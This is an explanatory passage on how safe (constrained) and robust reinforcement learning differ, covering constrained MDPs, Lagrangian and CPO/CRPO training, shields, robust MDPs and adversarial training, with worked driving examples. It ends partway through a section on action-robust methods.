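# Safe Reinforcement Learning and Robust Reinforcement Learning: How the Two Research Lines Diverged

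## The two problems and the terms they share

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of choices that earns as much reward as possible. Two of its subfields deal with things that can go wrong. Safe reinforcement learning measures harm separately from reward and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping harm within a limit. Robust reinforcement learning trains the agent to keep earning reward when conditions are worse than expected or an opponent interferes.

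Despite the similar names, a robust agent is often not a safe one, because the two research lines guard against different things. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes safe reinforcement learning as working "under the assumption of no adversary" and robust reinforcement learning as considering only "performance adversaries", which are disturbances that lower the agent's reward. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference a little more cautiously, saying that robust work typically leaves out constraints and constrained work often treats the environment as fixed. Both lines start from the same model and take most of their vocabulary from it.

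### The shared model

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a series of choices. At each step the world is in some state. The agent takes an action and collects a reward, and the world moves at random to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and the action, not on earlier history. $P$ denotes all of these transition probabilities.

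The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the usual ranking of policies. The most general policies can use the entire history so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state. A policy may also choose its action at random, for example turning left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. Randomization is unnecessary in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, but it starts to matter when the problem includes a limit on harm.

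The score of a policy is its return, the expected discounted total of reward:

$$J_r(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10 rather than infinity. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest return.

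### Adding a limit

A constrained MDP adds a cost $c_t$ to each step, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. The cost return, $J_c(\pi,P)$, is the expected discounted total of these costs, with the same formula as the return but with cost in place of reward. The cost threshold, $d$, is the largest cost return that a policy may have. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) call a policy feasible if it respects every threshold, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. They brought the framework to large neural networks, but took it from Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a book about a controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that minimises one cost subject to limits on the others.

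The threshold has to be on the same scale as the cost return, which is easy to get wrong. A cost of 0.05 at every step gives a discounted return of 0.5 when $\gamma = 0.9$, so a threshold of 0.05 would be ten times too strict for someone who meant "0.05 per step". *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many safe reinforcement learning tasks set the threshold on the undiscounted sum of costs over one episode, even though the usual formula discounts them.

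The limit also applies only on average, so a policy can meet it and still have some very bad runs. Li and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, in which a safety function of the state must stay at or above zero at every step. Researchers call both conditions "safety", but a guarantee about the average does not ensure that any particular run is safe.

### Doubting the model

So far $P$ has been fixed, even if the agent has to discover it. In practice, someone estimates $P$ from a finite record or builds it into a simulator, and the estimate will be somewhat off. Grand-Clément points out that a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may do badly under others, even close ones. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single $P$ with an uncertainty set, $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every transition model that is plausible given the data. A simple choice is all models with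 probabilities within some $\epsilon$ of the estimates, with a smaller $\epsilon$ where there are more observations. The goal is then to find the policy with the best worst-case performance over the set.

Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and then an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the member of $\mathcal{P}$ that is worst for the agent. The adversary represents the worst case and doesn't have to correspond to anything hostile in the world.

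Memory can be valuable when Nature chooses the model only once for the whole run, as in Grand-Clément's basic version of the game. In one example from the notes, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and two possible models swap which is which. The best policy without memory chooses between the actions with equal probability every time, so it reaches the good state half the time. An agent with memory can choose at random once, observe which state it reaches, and pick the correct action from then on.

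The survey by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, writes the robust problem in a general form in which the observed state, the action, the reward or the transition may be uncertain. Work on uncertain observations usually assumes that an adversary can shift a sensor reading by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a limit called its perturbation budget. Disturbances can also respond to what the agent does. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block and a hesitant one may prompt others to speed up. The paper models the other drivers as an adversary with its own policy, arguing that a fixed set of models cannot capture such reactions.

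### Four problems

A problem may or may not have a constraint, and it may or may not have an uncertain model. That gives four combinations.

| | No constraint | Constraint on harm |
|---|---|---|
| **One fixed model** | MDP: $\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi,P)$ | Constrained MDP: $\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi,P)$ subject to $J_c(\pi,P)\le d$ |
| **Adversary or uncertain model** | Robust MDP: $\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,P)$ | Robust constrained MDP: $\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,P)$ subject to $\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi,P)\le d$ |

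Safe reinforcement learning mostly falls in the top right cell and robust reinforcement learning in the bottom left. The bottom right cell is the general case. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) observe in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that dropping its constraints gives the robust MDP, and shrinking its uncertainty set to a single model gives the constrained MDP. This general case is fairly recent. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) built it by adding a constraint cost and a budget for that cost to a robust MDP, and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) applied the same combination to control tasks.

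### A car with two routes

A small example shows how much the four answers can differ. A car must make one trip by either of two routes. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a crash probability of 0.10, and the slow route has a reward of 6 and a crash probability of 0.01. A crash has a cost of 1, so the cost return equals the crash probability, and the threshold is 0.05. Discounting has no effect because there is only one decision.

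With no constraint and no uncertainty about the road, the car takes the fast route every time, earns a reward of 10, and crashes on one trip in ten.

The threshold limits the crash probability to 0.05. If the car takes the fast route with probability $x$, it crashes with probability $0.01 + 0.09x$ and its expected reward is $6 + 4x$. The reward increases with $x$, so the best policy raises $x$ until the crash probability reaches 0.05. This happens at $x = 4/9$, where the expected reward is about 7.78.

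Constrained problems generally can require a policy that randomises, as the car does when it picks its route with a weighted coin. Without the coin, the car would have to take the slow route every time and get only 6. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal stationary policy that needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. The car has one crash limit, so it needs only one extra route. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) acknowledges that it is hard to get people to accept randomisation in applications like driving, where they will ask who is accountable for a random choice.

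The same post addresses the objection that subtracting a penalty for crashes from the reward would make the constraint unnecessary. A well-chosen penalty can help find the answer, but a penalty alone does not define the same problem. In the car example, suppose each crash reduces the reward by $\lambda$. The fast route is then worth $10 - 0.10\lambda$ and the slow one $6 - 0.01\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below about 44.4, the best policy is always to take the fast route, which breaks the limit. If $\lambda$ is above that threshold, the best policy is always to take the slow route, which leaves most of the crash allowance unused. At the threshold, every mixture of the two routes has the same value, so the penalty gives no reason to choose 4/9 over any other mixture.

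The constrained optimum also has no slack. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a problem "tempting" when some policy gets more reward than the best feasible one, as the always-fast policy does here. They prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem, taken over a slightly enlarged class of policies, has a cost return exactly equal to the threshold. Any change in the environment that raises this policy's cost return, even slightly, will therefore make it violate the constraint.

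Suppose the road may be slippery. If it is, the crash probabilities double to 0.20 and 0.02, and the fast route's reward falls to 8 because the car has to slow down. The uncertainty set now has two members, the normal road and the slippery one. The constrained policy still takes the fast route with probability 4/9, so it crashes with probability 0.10 on the slippery road, twice the limit.

A planner that is robust in reward alone does no better. Its worst case is the slippery road, where its reward of $6 + 2x$ still increases with $x$. It therefore always takes the fast route, with a worst-case reward of 8 and a crash probability of 0.20. This choice is optimal for its problem, which does not account for crashes.

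The joint problem requires $0.02 + 0.18x \le 0.05$, which gives $x = 1/6$. The car earns 6.33 on the slippery road and 6.67 on the normal one.

| Problem | Probability of fast route | Normal road: reward, crash probability | Slippery road: reward, crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | 1 | 10, 0.10 | 8, 0.20 |
| Constrained MDP | 4/9 | 7.78, 0.05 | 6.89, 0.10 |
| Robust MDP | 1 | 10, 0.10 | 8, 0.20 |
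| Robust constrained MDP | 1/6 | 6.67, 0.025 | 6.33, 0.05 |

If the road is in fact normal, the joint policy earns about 14% less reward than the constrained policy would have, and it uses only half of its crash allowance. Protecting against the slippery road can also be impossible. With a threshold of 0.015, the slow route would be acceptable on the normal road, but no policy would meet the limit on the slippery road, so the joint problem would have no solution.

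### Two kinds of adversary

The slippery road in this example reduces both reward and safety, so a single adversary is enough, but that isn't always the case. Ganguly and colleagues stress that the worst disturbance for the reward need not be the worst one for the constraint. Li and colleagues train a performance adversary to lower the agent's reward and a separate safety adversary to make the agent break its constraint.

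Adding one more road condition makes the performance adversary and the safety adversary choose differently. Suppose the fast route may also have a traffic jam, which cuts its reward to 4 and its crash probability to 0.02, while the slow route stays as it was on the normal road. The constrained policy still takes the fast route with probability 4/9. Its expected reward is 6.89 on the slippery road and 5.11 in the jam, so a performance adversary picks the jam, where the crash probability is 0.014, well within the limit. A safety adversary picks the slippery road, where the crash probability is 0.10. Someone who tested this car only against the adversary that robust reinforcement learning normally supplies would see the reward drop by a third and the crash limit hold, and would conclude that the car was safe.

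## How a constrained agent is trained when nothing interferes

A computer can solve a constrained MDP exactly by planning if it has the transition probabilities. A learning agent has to find its policy from experience, but most training methods aim for the same solution, and the planning version shows what that solution looks like.

### Planning by counting visits

Optimising a policy directly is awkward, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches every other state. The usual way around this is to optimise the visits themselves. The occupancy measure $x(s,a)$ of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

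$$x(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor, walks into a room on its first move and stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corridor has an occupancy of 1 and the room has $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$.

The return is then the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and the cost return is the same sum with costs. Both are linear in $x$, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit this approach to Altman's 1999 book. With $\rho(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, the programme is:

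$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The last line is bookkeeping. It makes the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The policy can be read off the solution, since the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is that action's share of the visits to $s$. (The survey multiplies $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1, but leaves $d$ as it was. With that convention the threshold needs the same factor.)

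The linear programme also shows why the best policy may have to randomise. A linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. The car example has only one decision, so the region is a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast", and without a crash limit both corners are deterministic policies. The limit cuts the segment at 4/9 and creates a new corner there, where the policy randomises. More generally, a corner has at most one positive entry per equation or limit. Each state the agent visits needs one positive entry, which leaves at most one extra action for each cost limit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives this bound and notes that a stationary policy of this kind may keep randomising forever. The paper also constructs other optimal policies that randomise only a limited number of times along any path.

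Constrained problems also lose a property of ordinary MDPs, which have a single policy that is optimal from every starting point, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), when expected visits are limited, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal. Suppose half of the car's trips are cancelled before it reaches the junction. The limit of 0.05 applies to the average over all planned trips, so the car can now take the fast route every time and crash on 10% of the trips it makes. If the analysis started at the junction, the same policy would break the limit.

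### Putting a price on cost

The linear programme needs a known model and a manageable number of states. Learning methods usually replace the limit with a price. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost using a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, maximising this over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. The maximum, $g(\lambda)$, is never below the constrained optimum, because the extra term never lowers a feasible policy's objective. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimises $g(\lambda)$. Strong duality means that this minimum equals the constrained optimum.

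In the car example, $g(\lambda)$ is the larger of $10-0.05\lambda$ for the fast route and $6+0.04\lambda$ for the slow one. It is smallest at the tipping point found earlier, $\lambda \approx 44.4$, where both are about 7.78. This minimum equals the reward of the best mixed policy.

Plotting every policy as a point, with its cost return on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis, shows why this works. An agent can toss a biased coin before it starts and follow one of two policies for the whole run. Depending on the bias, this gives any point on the line segment between the two policies, so the set of achievable points is convex. The best feasible policy is on the upper edge of this set, and some straight line touches the set there without cutting through it. The slope of this line is the multiplier. If some policy keeps its cost return strictly below $d$, the line cannot be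 vertical, so a finite multiplier is enough.

Without mixing, the car's best feasible reward is 6 but the dual value is still 7.78, which leaves a duality gap of 1.78.

Altman also proved that, under suitable conditions, there is no duality gap for problems with countably infinite states. Finite problems have no gap even when no policy has slack, because they are linear programmes. Slack still helps a learning algorithm, since it limits how large the multiplier has to be. The slow route has slack of 0.04 and earns 1.78 less reward than the optimum, so the multiplier never needs to exceed $1.78/0.04 \approx 44.4$. These results assume a single transition model, and duality can fail when each policy is evaluated under its own worst-case model.

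### Learning the price

The Lagrangian method searches for the policy and the multiplier together. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average cost return, and train two value functions, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost.
3. Adjust the policy to increase estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost.
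4. Add $\eta\,(J_c-d)$ to $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and set $\lambda$ to zero if the result is negative.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train separate value functions for reward and cost, because the single value function that earlier work trained on the combined reward goes out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. They also divide the policy's update by $1+\lambda$, because a large $\lambda$ would otherwise cause destructively large steps.

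The car example illustrates the fourth step. Let $\eta = 400$, let $\lambda$ start at 0, and suppose for simplicity that the car finds the best route for the current $\lambda$ in every round.

| Round | $\lambda$ | Route | Crash probability | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 0.10 | +20 |
| 2 | 20 | fast | 0.10 | +20 |
| 3 | 40 | fast | 0.10 | +20 |
| 4 | 60 | slow | 0.01 | −16 |
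| 5 | 44 | fast | 0.10 | +20 |
| 6 | 64 | slow | 0.01 | −16 |

From round 4 on, the multiplier repeats a nine-round cycle in which the car takes the fast route four times and the slow route five times. Over the cycle, the car therefore takes the fast route 4/9 of the time, which is the optimal mixture, although no single round uses that mixture. For this reason, some algorithms with proofs return a mixture of the policies from many rounds. A neural network usually changes its policy gradually, so it can settle between the extremes, though it may swing back and forth on the way.

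A fixed penalty weight would avoid the swings, but someone would have to guess its value. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties, the robot ignored the limit at a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a weight of 5.

### Three attempts to reduce violations

Achiam and colleagues had a more basic objection to the Lagrangian method. It guarantees only the policy at convergence, so policies during training can break the limit. Their 2017 alternative, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates a new multiplier at every update. It looks for the small change to the policy that increases estimated reward the most while keeping the estimated cost return within $d$. The average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, must be at most $\delta$. The algorithm checks the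 proposed change against the sampled data and shrinks it if necessary. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

They prove that an exact update of this kind satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any state. This bound can be very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, it allows the cost return to exceed the threshold by 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the cost return can never exceed 100, so in this case the bound rules nothing out.

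The experiments support the method better than the bound does. CPO kept simulated robots close to their limits, while a Lagrangian baseline with the same type of policy update often overshot or undershot. In one task, the baseline roughly respected the limit until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

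CPO is more complicated to run, and it did not clearly win. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. They therefore kept the Lagrangian method and changed how it updates the multiplier. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and this makes it slow to react. PID control adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost since the last batch. With $\Delta = J_c - d$ and $I$ for the running sum of $\Delta$, kept at or above zero, the rule is

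$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\ J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 25, the previous batch had a cost of 20, the running sum starts at zero, and all three coefficients are 0.1. The ordinary rule uses only the middle term.

| Batch | Cost | $\lambda$, ordinary rule | $\lambda$, PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 28 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
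| 4 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Under the ordinary rule, the multiplier peaks in batch 3, when the cost is already falling. Under the PID rule, it peaks at the same time as the cost and then drops faster once the agent is back within the limit.

Stooke and colleagues measured total violations during training in four Safety Gym tasks, and adding the proportional term reduced them over a wide range of settings. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the swings, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and left the agent with less reward. The PID rule does not guarantee that any particular batch will respect the limit.

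*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) removed the multiplier. Its algorithm starts each round by estimating every cost return. If all of them are within their thresholds plus a small tolerance, it takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce one cost that exceeds this limit. The switch is immediate, whereas a multiplier can take many rounds to fall after the agent has become safe. At the end, the algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from those at which it took a reward step.

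For problems small enough to list every state, CRPO's shortfall in reward and its constraint violation are both provably at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. With neural networks, the best earlier bound on the violation for a multiplier method was $1/T^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate and 100 million at the second. However, CRPO's bound for neural networks includes an error that shrinks only with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. In two simple control tasks, CRPO got its costs under their limits much faster than a multiplier method with a tuned step size.

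### Averages and single steps

These algorithms all limit the expected total cost. This is sensible for wear or fuel use, but some limits must hold every time. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's joint, which may be permanently damaged if the torque is too high even once. If no trip were ever allowed to end in a crash, neither of the car's routes would be acceptable, since even the slow one has a crash probability of 0.01.

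*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint and shows how some of them are related. A limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states also limits the probability of ever visiting one. If the expected number is at most 0.05, so is the probability. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy may rarely enter unsafe states but stay in them for a long time when it does.

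Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a limit on each run's total cost into a rule for each step. The agent tracks its remaining budget and may never incur a cost larger than what is left. With a budget of 3 and no discounting, an agent that has already incurred a cost of 2 must keep its next cost to 1 or less. The state must include the remaining budget because the right action depends on it. Stricter rules usually reduce reward, as they point out, so the best choice depends on how bad a single violation would be.

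### Staying safe while learning

A limit can also apply either throughout training or only to the final policy. Crashes during training are acceptable in a simulator if the final policy is safe, but not on a real road. Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms separates guarantees that hold during training from those that hold only after convergence. It lists CRPO under the latter and gives CPO no safety guarantee. Kushwaha and colleagues, by contrast, describe CPO as keeping training safe. The table seems more accurate, because CPO's bound can be loose and the practical algorithm makes many approximations.

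*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to be within the limit in every learning episode. Its algorithm draws many models of the environment that are consistent with the data, and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the models agree more closely and the agent can try policies that it previously had to reject.

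The proof guarantees safety with high probability, but it requires a lot of prior knowledge. It needs an initial model with a known error bound, and at least one policy must be safe by a margin under every model within that bound. The paper argues that some requirement like this is unavoidable, because without any assumptions about the environment nobody can certify that even the first action is safe. The proof may also require a very large number of sampled models, although the paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice, including on real robots.

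A shield instead uses a model to check whether each action the agent proposes is safe, and replaces it with a safe one if it isn't. Kushwaha and colleagues describe two common designs. One uses formal verification on a simplified model of the environment to list in advance the actions that could lead to a forbidden state. The other makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the predicted next state within bounds. In the experiments they describe, the second design had no violations during training.

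A shield has to check far enough ahead that the agent always has a safe action left. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its shield checks only whether the next step causes a collision, the shield may not intervene until the car is 30 metres from a wall, when no action is safe. The shield therefore has to keep the car in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. This requirement also makes shields hard to build when disturbances are possible. A shield is only as reliable as its model, and an overly cautious shield may prevent the agent from ever learning about useful parts of the environment.

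### How many episodes it takes

Adding a constraint might be expected to make learning slower. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that it need not, at least in small problems. They consider $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and one limit on expected total cost. If the final policy may miss the best reward by $\varepsilon$ and exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, their algorithm needs about

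$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound for learning without any constraint, so no algorithm can do substantially better.

The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience and adjusts both rewards and costs to favour actions it has rarely tried. It then runs many rounds of multiplier updates inside the estimated model and mixes the resulting policies, much like averaging over the car's nine-round cycle.

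If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number of episodes needed rises to about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the slack of the safest policy, which is 0.04 for the car. A rough calculation explains the increase. The agent aims for a slightly lower limit so that errors in its estimates don't take it over the real one. Lowering the limit by $\Delta$ may mean following the safest policy a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of the time, which can lose up to $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. To keep that loss below $\varepsilon$, $\Delta$ can be at most $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, and the estimates must be accurate to within the same amount. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ in the first formula gives the second. With $H = 10$ and $\zeta = 1$, ruling out violations takes about 100 times as many episodes.

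"Zero violation" here describes the policy the algorithm returns. During learning, Liu and colleagues bound the sum of the differences between each episode's expected cost and the limit, so safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. By this measure, the car's nine-round cycle has no violation, even though the car breaks the limit in four of the nine rounds.

The guarantees also depend on the environment and the sensors. The Lagrangian, CPO and CRPO results concern expected cost in the environment where the agent trains, and they assume the agent observes the true state. Vignola and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the dynamics, but the real dynamics must fit their initial assumptions and stay the same. If the environment changes, an unchanged policy can break its limit, as the car's did on the slippery road. A faulty sensor can also cause the car to break its limit by making it choose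 an action meant for a different state.

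## How an agent is trained against an adversary that lowers its reward

Robust reinforcement learning deals with conditions that constrained training usually leaves out, such as changed roads and faulty sensors. The field began with planning methods for small problems and later moved to neural networks trained against a learned adversary.

### Planning for the worst model

*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) credits the basic theory of robust MDPs to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Both adapted dynamic programming, the standard way to plan in an ordinary MDP, to robust MDPs.

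Dynamic programming works with the value of each state, $v(s)$, which is the best return the agent can earn from there. In an ordinary MDP, this equals the reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation. A planner can start from a guess and apply the equation to every state again and again until the values settle. The robust version adds a minimum:

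$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains every plausible probability distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent picks the action, and then Nature picks the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that is worst for the agent.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.2. The expected next value is 8. If Nature can shift 0.1 of probability, it moves that amount from the good state to the bad one, and the expected next value falls to 7. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the action is then worth 7.3 instead of 8.2. A second action has the same reward but leads to a state worth 7.5 for certain, so the action is worth 7.75. A robust planner therefore chooses the second action, while an ordinary planner chooses the first.

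With more than two next states, Nature's choice is still easy to calculate when each probability can change by at most a fixed amount. Asadi and colleagues sort the next states by value and move as much probability as possible from the highest-value states to the lowest. Robust planning converges as fast as ordinary planning, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, about 44 rounds reduce the error a hundredfold.

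### Why the worst case has to be local

In the robust Bellman equation, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The equation gives the correct worst-case value only if the uncertainty set contains every combination of those choices, a property called rectangularity.

Suppose a cyclist has to cross two bridges on a day when the wind blows steadily from either the east or the west. An east wind lowers the reward by 2 points on the first bridge and has no effect on the second, and a west wind does the reverse, so the cyclist can lose at most 2 points. The robust Bellman equation subtracts 2 points at each bridge, as if the wind could change direction between bridges, for a total loss of 4. The result is a valid lower bound on the cyclist's reward, but it is too pessimistic.

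Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, distinguish two forms of rectangularity. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, Nature chooses separately for each action in each state, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Under $s$-rectangularity, Nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, so the best policy may have to randomise. In Grand-Clément's example of two models that swap the good and bad actions, choosing by coin toss helps because one action is good in either model. If Nature could choose separately for each action, it would make both bad, and the coin toss would not help.

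Uncertainty sets with neither property are much harder to plan for.

### What the 2026 results settled

Approximate solutions to rectangular problems have been easy to compute since 2005. In 2026, several papers on robust policy iteration showed that exact solutions are also feasible to compute. This method alternates between calculating the worst-case value of the current policy and switching to better actions.

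Suilen and Pérez consider $(s,a)$-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. They prove that finding a policy's worst-case value takes polynomial time, and that the whole algorithm does too if the discount factor is fixed. Asadi and colleagues prove a stronger result for sets in which each probability can vary by up to a fixed amount. Their bound is "strongly polynomial", meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of states and actions but not on how many digits the probabilities have. An older approach converted the problem into a game in which Nature had one move for each corner of the uncertainty set. This isn't efficient, because a set of this kind can have exponentially many corners.

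*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) extends the strongly polynomial bounds to several other common uncertainty sets. It also gives a single linear programme for finding the optimal robust value and all the optimal stationary policies. An ordinary or constrained MDP has a simple linear programme, but adding Nature's minimum directly can make the problem nonconvex. Zhong and Ye avoid this by writing a fixed number of policy iteration steps as linear constraints.

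These results have limits. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem. Under $s$-rectangularity, a robust MDP with only rational inputs can have an irrational optimal value, so no linear programme with rational coefficients can compute it.

### Training an opponent

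Exact planning needs a list of states and an explicit uncertainty set. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor argue in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) that it is often unclear how to obtain this set or extend exact planning to neural networks. A second learner can instead search for the worst disturbance.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to a 2005 paper by Morimoto and Doya, who took it from H-infinity control. This branch of control engineering treats disturbances and modelling errors as an opponent's moves in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Morimoto and Doya trained a "disturber" alongside the agent, and Pinto and colleagues did the same with deep neural networks.

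They reasoned that an inaccurate simulator has much the same effect as an extra force. For example, if a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, it is as if something were pushing against the robot's feet. Their adversary therefore applies forces to chosen parts of a simulated robot, and it receives $-r$ whenever the agent receives $r$. Training repeats two steps:

1. Keep the adversary fixed, run both policies together, and update the agent to increase its reward.
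2. Keep the agent fixed, run both again, and update the adversary to reduce the agent's reward.

The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise adapt to one pattern of pushes. In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, for example, the adversary learns to push in the direction the cart is already going when the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright. Pushing the other way would be less effective because the agent could use the push to slow the cart and steady the pole.

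Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents for each of five tasks. With no disturbance, the best adversarially trained agent got a higher reward than the best ordinary one on two tasks and about the same on the other three. On one of those two tasks, which used a two-legged walker, the rewards were 5,854 and 5,418. The adversarially trained agents also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction after training.

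In theory, the game has an equilibrium where neither side can gain by changing its policy. Training two neural networks alternately is not guaranteed to reach it, so good results in these experiments do not establish a worst-case reward.

### Interfering with actions

Tessler and colleagues had the adversary interfere with the robot's actions instead of its surroundings. In the first of their two models, which resembles an occasional sudden shove, the robot carries out the agent's action with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's with probability $\alpha$. If the agent's best action is worth 8, the worst available action is worth 2 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the state is worth $0.9\times 8 + 0.1\times 2 = 7.4$.

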